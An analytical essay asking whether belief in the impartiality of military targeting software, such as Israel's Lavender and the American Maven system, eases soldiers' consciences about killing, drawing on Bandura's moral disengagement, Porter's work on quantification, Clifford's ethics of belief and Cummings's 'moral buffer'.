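# Algorithmic Objectivity as Moral License for Lethal Decisions

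## The question, and the terms it needs

Algorithmic objectivity is the belief that a computed output is impartial because a machine produced it. Armed forces now use software to sift surveillance data and propose people and places to attack, so the belief bears on decisions about killing. A soldier who holds it may treat a name on a target list as a fact, when the name is also the result of choices made by him, his commanders and the software's designers. People disagree about whether, and how, this belief makes killing easier on the conscience.

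Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a report for +972 Magazine, describes an Israeli system of that name that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The report is based on the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. defended the system in terms that capture much of the dispute. He said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He added that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and said of the system: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

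B. claims that a statistical method picks targets more accurately than a grieving man, and that the method's coldness eased the consciences of the people using it. These claims are independent, since operators could be just as troubled using an accurate machine, or feel relieved using an inaccurate one.

The evidence for the accuracy claim is thin. By the officers' account, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, judged that Lavender was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and then let officers adopt its lists wholesale. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked as targets. The check also did not compare Lavender with human judgment. Before the war, an officer had to cross-check the evidence against a person, find the address and establish when the target was home, which was feasible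 for a few dozen senior commanders but not for tens of thousands of junior ones. The army could also have used a shorter list, so B.'s mourning soldier was not the only alternative to the machine. In Somalia, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that early American military AI reduced harm.

The conscience claim is harder to interpret, because "easier" has at least two meanings. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* applies the word to carrying out large numbers of strikes, which could be a point about workload, and B. did say elsewhere that the procedure saved a lot of time. But in the full interview the word comes straight after a sentence about bereavement, where a psychological reading fits better. Even on that reading, it is unclear whether the coldness relieved him of guilt or of the fear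 of acting out of rage.

### Moral disengagement

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people do harm without the self-reproach their own standards would normally bring. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) argues that people monitor their own conduct, compare it with standards they learned growing up, and approve of or condemn themselves accordingly. Because they anticipate the condemnation, they hold back. But this restraint works only when something activates it, and people can leave it inactive without giving up their standards. On Bandura's account, armies turn ordinary people into fighters by changing what killing means to them, without changing their personalities or morals.

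Bandura lists eight mechanisms and sorts them by what they alter. Three concern the act. Moral justification presents the harm as serving a worthy end, such as defending one's country. Euphemistic labeling gives it an innocuous name, as when bombers "service" a target. Advantageous comparison sets it beside something worse (B.'s choice of comparison may be a small example). Two concern the agent. In displacement of responsibility, people see their act as the doing of whoever ordered or authorized it. In diffusion of responsibility, they divide responsibility among so many people that nobody feels it. One concerns the effects, which people ignore, minimize or distort. The last two concern the victim. Dehumanization strips the victim of human qualities, and attribution of blame treats the victim, or the force of circumstances, as the cause of the harm.

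The two mechanisms that work on the agent matter most here, since a machine looks like an obvious place to put responsibility. Bandura's main evidence for displacement comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter commanded volunteers to hurt another person and told them that he took full responsibility. More volunteers obeyed to the end when the person giving the commands was more legitimate and closer at hand. Bandura warns that superiors in real organizations are rarely so open. They avoid accepting responsibility in advance and take care not to learn what they would rather not know. Subordinates need a strong sense of duty to do their jobs well, so they don't become mindless instruments either. Bandura therefore separates duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. The people he worries about, who could include an analyst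 working carefully through a target list, have a strong sense of duty but feel very little accountability for those effects.

Group decisions, collective action and the division of labor diffuse responsibility. Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) let supervisors punish poor work with electric shocks of varying strength, though no one actually received the shocks. Supervisors chose harsher punishments when they shared responsibility as a group than when each decided alone. Division of labor acts more slowly. Once a job is split into routine parts, people concentrate on doing their own part efficiently and stop asking what the whole job is for. Bandura quotes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions and said that he "wasn't the executioner".

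Later, in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, Bandura (2017) applied the eight mechanisms to American drone strikes. In his account, lower officials displace responsibility by shifting decisions to higher ones, so it still rests with human beings. He noted that profiles of suspicious behavior tend to produce false positives, but he treated this as a fault in the intelligence and did not ask whether a profile might ease the conscience of the person relying on it.

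Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, used fieldwork to challenge Bandura's account of drone crews. He had interviewed 72 members of the British Reaper drone community and watched strikes as they happened. The crews he met sometimes followed one man for weeks, saw him play with his children, and stayed on station after the strike to watch the family receive the body. They regularly refused shots that might kill civilians. Lee concluded that high-definition video engaged them morally rather than detaching them. Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, replied that soldiers can be morally engaged in a mission and disengaged in the killing it requires. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because troubled and untroubled crews would both fit it. Lee's evidence does at least rule out the idea that distance and technology numb every operator. What the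 technology shows the operator matters, and a score shows far less of a person than weeks of video do.

### From data to strike

A decision-support system is software that ranks, scores or recommends while a person makes the formal decision. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the military versions take in all kinds of data, generate information for each user, let users build their own displays, automate steps that follow a decision, share a common picture, and connect to older systems. Lavender scores people. The American Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, labels objects in imagery and proposes ways to strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

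The sequence below combines the two systems. At every step somebody could treat as settled a thing that is still open.

1. Data. Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents; Maven, in one 2024 deployment, drew on 179 sources. A user may take it as settled that a phone belongs to a certain man, though Gazans constantly lent, lost and swapped phones during the war. The same thing happens with maps. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, recounts a missile strike that killed over 170 people at a school in Minab, on a site that American intelligence maps still showed as part of a military base. Officials blamed human error, and whether AI had any part in it is unclear.
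2. Score. Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by resemblance to known militants. A user may read the resemblance as membership.
3. Threshold. Commanders fix the score above which a person counts as a target or goes to review. Where they put it is a choice, but an officer further down the line may see only the names that came out above it.
4. Ranked queue. Maven users can generate lists by type of target and rank them by strategic importance. In a demonstration that Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* describes, the Pentagon's AI chief moved a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". What looks settled here is that the next item deserves a strike at all, and that the only thing left to decide is when. "You have another 36,000 waiting," one Israeli officer said of Lavender's list.
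5. Human review. Analysts using Maven are supposed to validate the labels that the software puts on objects. B. spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's junior targets, enough to check from the voice that the target was a man. Everything else about the target he took as given.
6. Approval. An officer authorizes the attack, after an estimate of how many civilians it will kill. The estimate is itself a number that the officer may accept without asking where it came from. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system links sensor to weapon, which leaves approval as the last human act.
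7. Strike. Israeli tracking software sent an alert when a marked man reached home, and the air force bombed the house. Sometimes he was no longer inside, because nobody had checked again.

The Israeli army denies this account of the review. Its spokesperson told Abraham that the systems are "auxiliary tools", that an analyst must independently verify every target, and that no such kill list existed. Human review is a real barrier if the army is right, but it was a formality if the officers are right, and B. called his own part in it "a stamp of approval". American commanders give a similar assurance. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote at the head of their paper. Witnesses before Congress that September warned that human approval may not secure human control, as Oliverio (2026) reports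 in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Strictly, the term may not apply to a 20-second review. A reviewer who had no duty to open the raw intelligence had little contrary evidence in front of him to ignore. He could go wrong without any bias, by believing what the procedure led him to believe.

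### "I was told to" and "it was shown to be so"

Abraham's sources gave two different reasons for acting on Lavender's output. In the text on Green Social Thought, they say the army in effect asked them to treat the output "as an order". One of them also explains the reasoning behind the protocol by saying that you may not know the machine is right about this man, but "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it."

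A source has command authority if people accept its word as a reason to do something, and cognitive authority if they accept its word as a reason to believe something. An order has the first kind, and a statistic has the second if people trust it. Each kind supports a different excuse for killing. Someone who says "I was told to" can think the killing was wrong and still feel that whoever gave the order is responsible for it. Someone who says "it was shown to be so" can take full responsibility for the killing and think it was right, because they believe the man they killed was a militant. If both then learn that he was a civil defense worker with a militant's old phone, the first can still use the same excuse, because the order was real. The second can now claim only that the method was sound on average.

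In practice the two are hard to separate. When an army orders its officers to believe a machine, it gives them both excuses at once, and an officer may not know which one they are relying on. The question is whether believing that a target output is impartial itself reduces a person's self-reproach, beyond what orders, distance, haste and hatred of the enemy already do.

A belief that did so would be a license, meaning whatever makes a harmful act seem permitted to the person doing it or to those who judge it. The actor and the judges may accept different licenses. B. appeals to the machine when explaining himself, while the army's spokesperson answers critics by appealing to the analyst who checks it. In psychology, "moral licensing" means that a good deed makes a person feel entitled to a later bad one. For example, an officer who called off a strike in the morning to spare a family might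 feel free to check less carefully in the afternoon. Algorithmic license requires no earlier good deed or sense of earned credit. When B. says of Lavender that "it has proven itself", he is describing the system's record of being right, which gives him a reason to trust its output but no moral credit of his own.

There are four competing views of what that trust does. The first is that apparent objectivity is a separate route to moral disengagement, because the output makes a choice look like a finding. Rule-bound numbers do much the same in the historian Theodore Porter's work on mechanical objectivity, the ideal of reaching results by fixed procedure so that personal judgment cannot affect them. The second is that this is only displacement of responsibility, with the machine in place of the commanding officer. The third, which draws on interviews by the sociologist Ori Schwarz, is that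 people decide on other grounds and use the numbers to justify the decision afterwards. The fourth takes B.'s distrust of the grieving soldier at face value and is that impersonal calculation restrains killing that anger would otherwise drive.

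## The view that machine outputs make a choice look like a finding

The basic idea behind this view comes from *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter's book about accountants, actuaries and engineers. Porter asked why public officials came to rely so heavily on numbers and fixed rules. He thought distrust explained more than the usual answer, which was that officials were copying physics. An official whom powerful outsiders suspect of bias can't expect people to accept his personal judgment, as a hereditary ruler or a respected doctor can, so he needs to show that anyone who followed the same rules would have reached the same result. Porter wrote that quantification is a way of "making decisions without seeming to decide".

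### How a dam became a measurement

Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defenses and waterways. He recounts in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that the Corps at first worked within a system of patronage. The congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and rarely looked hard at its calculations. In 1936 Congress required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. Spending on dams grew enormously in the same years, and so did opposition from electricity companies, which objected to power from public dams, and from railroads, which objected to canals. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps' sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rates. They rarely won, but they made it very hard for the Corps to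 defend a project by appealing to its engineers' discretion.

The worst quarrel was inside the government, between the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the West. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on how the dam's benefits for flood control compared with its benefits for irrigation. Each agency calculated these benefits by its own method, and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. To avoid another one, officials brought in academic economists to standardize the calculation.

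The question of who should build the dam was political. After it was turned into a measurement, the politics remained in the assumptions about which benefits to count and how to value them, but anyone who disliked the result now had to argue with the method. Rose similarly argues in *Governing by Numbers* that when an index determines whether pensions rise, a political choice looks like the working of "automatic technical mechanisms".

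Porter doesn't think this turned economists into secret rulers. People involve them in important decisions on the assumption that they can't impose their own wishes, which he calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Experts with enough standing can have influence without this presumption. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, singles out its chapter on high-energy physicists, who rely mainly on a finely graded trust in one another.

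All of this concerns how decisions look to outsiders. Porter's evidence comes from hearings, budgets and bureaucratic rivalries. It doesn't show that a favorable ratio eased anyone's mind about flooding land, and the Corps' engineers knew where their figures came from. He comes closer to the question of conscience in an interview with Adam Florin for the magazine Triple Canopy. Florin reminded him of the book's phrase "moral distance encouraged by a quantitative method", and of the American philanthropists who used statistics to learn about kinds of people they didn't care to know personally. Porter answered that discretion has its own dangers, because officials who hand out welfare according to their own sense of need may favor people close to them, and anyone they see as different does badly.

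### Objectivity as a virtue

To explain anything about conscience, the view must show why a person would value impersonality for its own sake, even with no critic watching. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, also historians of science, give a reason in *Objectivity* (2007). They study the makers of scientific atlases, the books of pictures from which anatomists, botanists and others learned what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers corrected what they saw to show an ideal or typical form, and took pride in the skill this needed. By the later nineteenth century, many of their successors saw such correction as a temptation, and wanted a camera or a fixed procedure to make the picture with as little of themselves in it as possible. Daston and Galison call this mechanical objectivity, and treat it as a moral ideal as well as a technique because it took self-restraint.

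Their opening example is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops from what he glimpsed in a brief flash of light. His published drawings were symmetrical, but when he photographed the splashes in 1894, they were lopsided. He went back to his original sketches and found many irregular ones, which he had left out because no irregularity occurred twice.

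Porter finds the same moral tone in Karl Pearson, the founder of modern mathematical statistics. Pearson wrote that a scientist must "strive at self-elimination in his judgments", and he believed that education in scientific method would make people better citizens. (He didn't think that calculation was automatic, though. Porter told Florin that Pearson complained about young scientists who just followed textbooks.)

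An analyst who has absorbed this ideal can cite a machine's output to defend himself against critics, but he also feels conscientious when he defers to it and self-indulgent when he overrules it on a hunch. B.'s preference for Lavender over a grieving soldier fits this ideal. If one of the analyst's standards is to keep himself out of the result, deferring to the machine may satisfy a conscience that is working normally.

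In *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014), the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie wrote that the owners of search engines and social media cite the technical character of their products as a guarantee of impartiality. He compared this promise of algorithmic objectivity with objectivity in journalism, which rests on training and professional norms. Readers can complain when a reporter breaks those norms. The claim that an algorithm is objective rests mostly on the idea that a machine can't take sides.

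That thought is weaker than what the Corps had to offer, because a railroad's representative could ask the Corps about its interest rate and dispute the answer. Lavender had inferred its own rule from data, and an officer with 20 seconds to review a name on its list had no time to ask what the rule was. The list looked as impersonal as the Corps' arithmetic, but the officer had no practical way to challenge it.

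### Authority over belief and over action

Patrick Wilson, a philosopher and library scholar, introduced the term cognitive authority in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983). He argued that people learn most of what they know about the wider world from others, and that they consider some of those people more worth hearing than others. He contrasted cognitive authority with the authority to command, which he called administrative authority.

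Several features of his account apply to machines. Books, instruments and institutions can have cognitive authority, as people can. This authority differs from expertise, since an expert whom nobody believes doesn't have it. It is also limited to particular subjects. The army's sample check of Lavender tested only affiliation with Hamas. An officer who took that check as grounds for bombing a particular house that night was extending the machine's authority to questions the check did not cover, such as whether the man was at home and who else was there.

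In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. They agree that the arbitrator's decision will replace the reasons they had been arguing about, so either of them can think the decision is wrong and still be bound by it. Raz thought that an expert's view similarly replaces one's own assessment of the evidence. In both cases, deference is justified if people do better by deferring than by judging for themselves. One of the officers Abraham interviewed defended Lavender in nearly this way when he said that "statistically it's fine".

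A soldier ordered to kill a man still has his own opinion of him, and that opinion can trouble the soldier's conscience. An analyst who accepts a finding about the man adopts it as his own opinion, so he has no conflicting view left to trouble him.

### The argument in steps

A score can only supply a belief about a man, not order a strike. The army's rules then determine what soldiers may do to men of that kind. The argument that there is a separate route to disengagement depends on this distinction.

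1. An analyst accepts an output as showing that a certain man is a militant.
2. He admits his own part in what follows. If someone asks, he says that he approved the strike.
3. He doesn't think that he has broken any rule, because his own standards and his army's rules both allow soldiers to kill militants.
4. He sees no decision to answer for. Given the finding and the rules, approval seems to follow, and he assumes that any competent colleague would have given it.
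5. Self-reproach begins when people notice a gap between their conduct and their standards. He notices none, so it never begins.

The view depends mainly on the claim that the analyst sees no decision to make. Without that claim, he has only made a mistake about a fact, as soldiers in every war have done. He could have opened the raw intelligence, asked how often such names turn out to be wrong, or refused, but reading a result off a screen doesn't feel like turning those options down. A scout who looks through binoculars and says "that's him" is more likely to feel that he has committed himself to something.

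The effect should also show up afterwards, if the man turns out to have been a civilian. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale discuss an American strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A Pentagon investigation called it an "honest mistake". Talbert and Wolfendale point out that, under that description, the people involved can properly express regret but have no reason to feel guilt. Someone who took a target output as a finding would be in the same position, sorry about what happened but not thinking that he had done wrong.

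None of Bandura's eight mechanisms matches this neatly. The analyst isn't handing his responsibility to a superior or sharing it with a group. He needs no noble cause, euphemisms or flattering comparison, and he knows the strike will kill. The two mechanisms that concern the victim come closest, since calling a man a militant makes him liable to attack and a score from 1 to 100 describes very little about a person. But an analyst can believe a man is a militant without blaming or despising him, and that belief is enough to permit the strike.

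A defender of Bandura could fairly reply that his theory can accommodate this view. People disengage by seeing what they do differently, and seeing a choice as a finding is one way to do that. The view would then add a ninth mechanism to Bandura's list and leave the rest of his theory unchanged. This would be a more modest claim than a rival theory of how people live with killing, but easier to defend.

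### What Schwarz, Suchman and Emery claim about war

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, comes closest to making this argument about weapons. She doubts that the people who use systems such as Maven can exercise morally meaningful control over them. Under time pressure, people fall back on automatic reasoning, which leads them to overlook doubts and missing evidence, and the machine "effectively becomes the authoritative decision expert". The machine also gains authority because users can't see how it works. They credit it with more reason and purpose than it has, and come to see themselves as novices beside an expert.

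Schwarz's most useful example sets a machine beside a commander. If a commander orders a strike that disadvantages people with darker skin, the operator probably knows something about that commander's background and prejudices, and may be able to challenge the order on moral grounds. If an AI system has the same bias, the operator has much less to go on. This suggests that cognitive authority can be harder to resist than command authority, although armies punish people for disobeying commanders. She also cites an image classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. (Its makers had chosen the training pictures to produce that flaw, so it illustrates the danger without showing how common it is.)

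Schwarz does not separate this argument from others. She warns that people risk "abdicating" their responsibility and discusses the habit of attributing agency and blame to technology, which are both claims about displacement. Her evidence for deference comes mostly from general research on automation. The one study of military personnel she describes, a 2017 master's thesis, found that they saw autonomous weapons as having a mind and agency of their own. That finding fits with people blaming a machine at least as well as it fits with their believing it. She predicts that the capacity for moral agency may "atrophy", but she reports no evidence about the feelings of people who approve strikes from a machine's list.

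Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology, argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that American officials systematically confuse a weapon's precision with the correct identification of its target, and treat the first as evidence of the second. A missile can hit exactly the house its crew chose and still kill the wrong man. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested that no earlier weapon had made it easier to tell an al-Qaeda terrorist from an innocent civilian. Suchman compares this with figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on American strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, 52 were known high-profile targets and 724 were known civilians or children. The remaining 2,565, more than three quarters, appear only as "other". The figures don't show that most of the dead were civilians, but they do show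 how little anyone could establish in public about who had been killed, however precise the strikes were.

This helps explain how a false identification can seem confirmed. On screen, the crew sees the bomb hit its target and the house collapse as planned, but none of this shows who the man was. Suchman also asks about the 150,000 images that people labeled by hand to train an early version of Maven. One reported category was "ISIS pickup truck". A person has to decide that a truck in an image belongs to ISIS, but a user who later sees the label on a screen may take it as something the camera recorded.

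*The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) extends the argument to Gaza and criticizes the "pseudo-objectivity enabled by datafication". It also quotes the Israeli military's spokesperson, Daniel Hagari, who said of the bombing that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The remark fits the view poorly, because an army that says this openly must be relying on some other moral license, at least in front of that audience. Its intelligence officers may still have needed to believe their lists were accurate.

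John Emery, a scholar of the ethics of war, writes about software that estimates how many civilians a strike will kill, including a program American forces called "bugsplat". In *War by Algorithm*, Emery (2019) writes that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the program predicted that 22 of 30 planned bombing raids would each kill more than 30 civilians. General Tommy Franks said, "Go ahead, we're doing all 30." Emery argues that such tools let officials "tick the ethical box of due care" with technology they believe to be neutral. In *Ethics of war* (2019), a UC Irvine profile of his work, he says that the program "turned ethics into a keystroke" and that running an algorithm is not the same as exercising due care. In *Probabilities towards death*, he calls the wider change a move from practical judgment to "computational techno-ethics".

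The Franks story supports only part of the argument. The estimate was bad news, and Franks visibly decided to go ahead in spite of it, so nobody could mistake his choice for a finding. But consulting the forecast before he gave the order may have made him feel that he had done things properly and broken no rule.

Emery's dissertation also includes evidence against any simple link between calculation and an easy conscience. In the early 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American defense research institute, laid circles representing hydrogen bomb damage over maps of the Soviet Union and worked out that 55 bombs would kill 35 million people. The historian Fred Kaplan, whom Emery quotes, says that these first analysts found the experience "shocking, disturbing and painful". A later generation discussed such figures casually. Both generations worked with much the same calculation, so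 habit probably dulled the horror more than the arithmetic did.

*Killer Robots*, Emery's 2018 CASTAC blog post about the American surveillance program SKYNET, gives a better example for the view. SKYNET used mobile phone records to rate people on more than 80 properties, such as whom they traveled with and whether they swapped SIM cards. According to leaked slides, the highest-scoring person was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. A journalist who covers militants may well travel and make calls much as a militant does. Zaidan's job made the mistake obvious, but if an obscure man had received the same score for equally innocent reasons, someone reading the list would have had no evidence that the score was wrong.

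Emery's critics can point out that casualty estimation saves lives. McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* finds that the American procedure "dramatically reduces" collateral damage in planned operations when forces follow it, and that it strengthens political accountability. This is compatible with Emery's claim about conscience, since a procedure can both protect civilians and reassure the people who use it, but it means their reassurance may be partly justified. McNeal's *Guest Post* for the website Lawfare also shows a limit to that justification. Specialists map the area at risk by combining data on a weapon's blast and fragments with information about terrain and buildings, after someone has positively identified the target. If that identification is wrong, even an excellent estimate of harm to the neighbors doesn't correct the main error.

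Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, warns that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as states "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". The laws of war require people to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Human Rights Watch argues that decision-makers who can't examine how a system reached its output are applying the law to a description of the situation that they can't test.

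The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. (The United States has refused to adopt the protocol, as Talbert and Wolfendale note, and Israel has not joined it either.) A system that is right nine times in ten leaves a good deal of doubt about each name, but an officer who sees only the names above the threshold doesn't see the doubt that the rule addresses.

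Human Rights Watch is campaigning for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It is concerned with legal standards, so it makes no claim about anyone's self-reproach. It relies on Abraham's reporting for its account of Lavender, so its warning is a legal argument for taking that report seriously and does not independently confirm what the officers did or felt.

### Error or disengagement?

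Someone could accept most of this and still object that it describes a mistake rather than moral disengagement. Suppose the analyst sincerely believes that the man on the list is a militant. His standards allow him to kill militants, so he has applied them to a false belief rather than evaded them. Nobody would call a nurse morally disengaged for giving the wrong drug from a mislabeled bottle. The objection is serious because the argument in steps depends on the analyst believing the output, and the more completely he believes it, the less he seems to need to disengage from his standards.

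In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the English mathematician and philosopher William Kingdon Clifford describes a shipowner whose sincerity doesn't excuse him. The man is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and it occurs to him that he ought to have it overhauled, at great expense. The thought makes him unhappy, so he tells himself that the ship has come safely through many voyages and storms, that Providence will look after these families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. He becomes sincerely convinced that the ship is safe. He watches it leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance when it sinks.

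Clifford judges the shipowner guilty of the deaths because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The owner had formed his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had been sound and had made the voyage safely, though nobody would have found out. By the same reasoning, an officer who approves a name after stifling a doubt about it does wrong even when the name belongs to a militant.

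The story answers the objection because the shipowner is both sincere and evasive. He has a standard against drowning people, and he acquired his belief to get rid of the doubts that were about to make him apply it. That is moral disengagement, even though by the end he is no longer hiding anything from himself. A machine's output makes the same process easier. The shipowner had to persuade himself with thoughts of Providence and the honesty of builders, while an officer who doubts a name already has a respectable reason to dismiss the doubt. B.'s remark that Lavender "has proven itself" resembles the shipowner's thought about all those safe voyages, though B. at least had a sample check to support it.

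How widely this view applies depends on who had doubts. It best fits officers who knew that about one name in ten was wrong and let the lists through anyway, if they then stopped thinking about the errors. But an officer may have kept the error rate clearly in mind and decided that winning the war was worth it. He would then have stifled no doubts, and his justification would be an ordinary moral one in which the machine's apparent objectivity played little part.

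The story doesn't cover an analyst who saw only a name, never learned the error rate and had no reason to ask. Talbert and Wolfendale would not necessarily excuse him. They argue that people can be to blame for harm they didn't foresee if they cared too little about the victims to foresee it. They even blame a torturer whom propaganda has convinced, through no fault of his own, that torture is permissible, because his acts still express disregard for the prisoner. But their argument could show that the analyst is blameworthy without showing that he had disengaged from anything, so the objection still holds in his case. If anyone stifled a doubt, it was whoever designed a procedure that kept the doubt from reaching him.

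People who have made an honest mistake have no reason to avoid learning about it, so avoidance could be a sign that someone has stifled a doubt, as Clifford's shipowner did. Abraham's sources said that after strikes on junior targets, the army dropped its usual check on who had died. They said this was to save time, which may well be true. The shipowner had a practical reason too, since the overhaul would have been very expensive.

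## The view that this is displacement of responsibility

B. said of Lavender that "the machine did it coldly". Lavender had produced a list of names and B. had approved them, but he described the machine as the one that acted. People who think Bandura's theory already covers these cases can cite this remark. If B. saw the strikes as Lavender's doing, he was displacing responsibility, and the theory needs no ninth mechanism to explain why he found them easier.

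Displacement of responsibility requires only authorization, not an order. Defenders of a separate mechanism say that an analyst who accepts a finding isn't handing his responsibility to anyone, since the finding doesn't order him to do anything. But experts often authorize acts without ordering them. A site manager sends workers into a trench because an engineer has certified it, and if the trench collapses, he will say that the engineer passed it. In Milgram's experiments, which are Bandura's main evidence, the experimenter had no rank over the volunteers and no power to punish them. He was a scientist, and many of them treated his word as permission. People can treat a machine's output as permission too, and "the system said so" then shifts responsibility for the act in the same way as "the captain said so."

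This reply also applies to the analyst who sees no decision to answer for. He knows that somebody or something has decided that a man will die. If he doesn't think he made that decision himself, he presumably thinks the software did, or the people who built it and set its threshold. That looks like ordinary displacement of responsibility. Haste, opacity and respect for expertise would all make displacement easier, so evidence of them can't show that some other mechanism is at work.

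The weak point of this view is that people don't usually hold instruments responsible for actions. A surgeon who removes a tumor found by a scan doesn't think the scanner is responsible for the operation. She thinks the operation was hers and was right, so she has no reason to disown it. People displace responsibility only for acts they would otherwise reproach themselves for, and only onto something that could plausibly be responsible. The view therefore depends largely on whether users of targeting software treat it as a measuring instrument or as a colleague who can bear responsibility.

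### Cummings's moral buffer

Mary Cummings, then an engineer at MIT, argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that users often treat a decision support system as a colleague. She was writing for people who design the screens of weapons and medical systems, and warned that such a screen can become a "moral buffer" that lets users distance themselves from what they are doing.

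Part of this is remoteness, since a person at a screen may be a thousand miles from the people a missile kills. The other part is that people assign responsibility to computers. Airline pilots ask about their flight computers, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" People talk this way most about systems that act on their own and give little feedback. Cummings also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. These students knew more than most people about how programs work, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why people blame computers.

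Cummings says that a moral buffer is related to Bandura's moral disengagement but distinct from it. Disengagement happens in a person, whereas the buffer is an artifact or procedure that makes it less clear who is accountable and can be a "conduit" for disengagement. On this account, new technology gives people new occasions for an old mechanism, and may give those occasions to more people. Cummings points out that the users of a weapons interface may be decision-makers with authority of their own, who can't say that they were just following orders. They could instead say that they followed a machine's recommendation.

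Cummings's main example is APACHE, a hospital scoring system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. It predicts well for groups of patients but less reliably for individuals, and its designers intended it only for doctors to consult. She imagines that if it kept making good recommendations, overworked staff could come to rely on it, its advice could become the default, and a doctor who turned off a patient's life support could end up saying that the computer had made the decision.

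The imagined doctor is displacing responsibility, but this began with trust in the system's accuracy. Another doctor with the same trust might say, "I turned it off, because the score showed that treatment was futile." This doctor takes responsibility for the decision and may be just as untroubled by it. Cummings doesn't discuss this difference, and she doesn't report testing how users of APACHE or any weapon felt. Another of her examples doesn't depend on trust or displacement. A military planning tool had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, which she thought could make planning a lethal strike feel like a game.

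The claim that the machine did it is also more false for some systems than for others, depending on how they divide the work between people and computers. Cummings describes the Patriot missile batteries of the 2003 Iraq war, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot operator who failed to press the veto button could say with some truth that the computer had fired. Lavender's users had to approve each name, so B. leaves out more of his own part when he says that the machine did it.

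### The computer as scapegoat

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had described a similar shift of responsibility in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, though her subject was public blame. She listed four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers: many people contribute to a system, so no one of them clearly caused the harm; programmers treat bugs as inevitable; people blame the computer; and software companies own their products without accepting liability for them.

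*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Nissenbaum, revisits the four barriers. Her analysis starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, on which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through their own fault. A computer is often the nearest cause of a harm, but it has no intentions and so can't be at fault. Nissenbaum compared blaming it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. People still blame computers, partly because computers have taken over jobs in which humans used to answer for mistakes. She wrote that once people have found one explanation, they tend to underestimate "the further role and responsibility of human agents".

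Blaming a computer is "just plausible enough to tempt us", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, whereas hardly anyone would get away with blaming a bullet. The entry adds that the illusion of having handed over a decision is especially strong when a system acts without human oversight, and when it "has become established as an expert" in its field. The displacement view can therefore include trust, since people may find it easier to hand responsibility to a machine that they believe is usually right. Those who think trust works through a separate mechanism would need cases in which it eases the conscience of someone who still regards the decision as his own.

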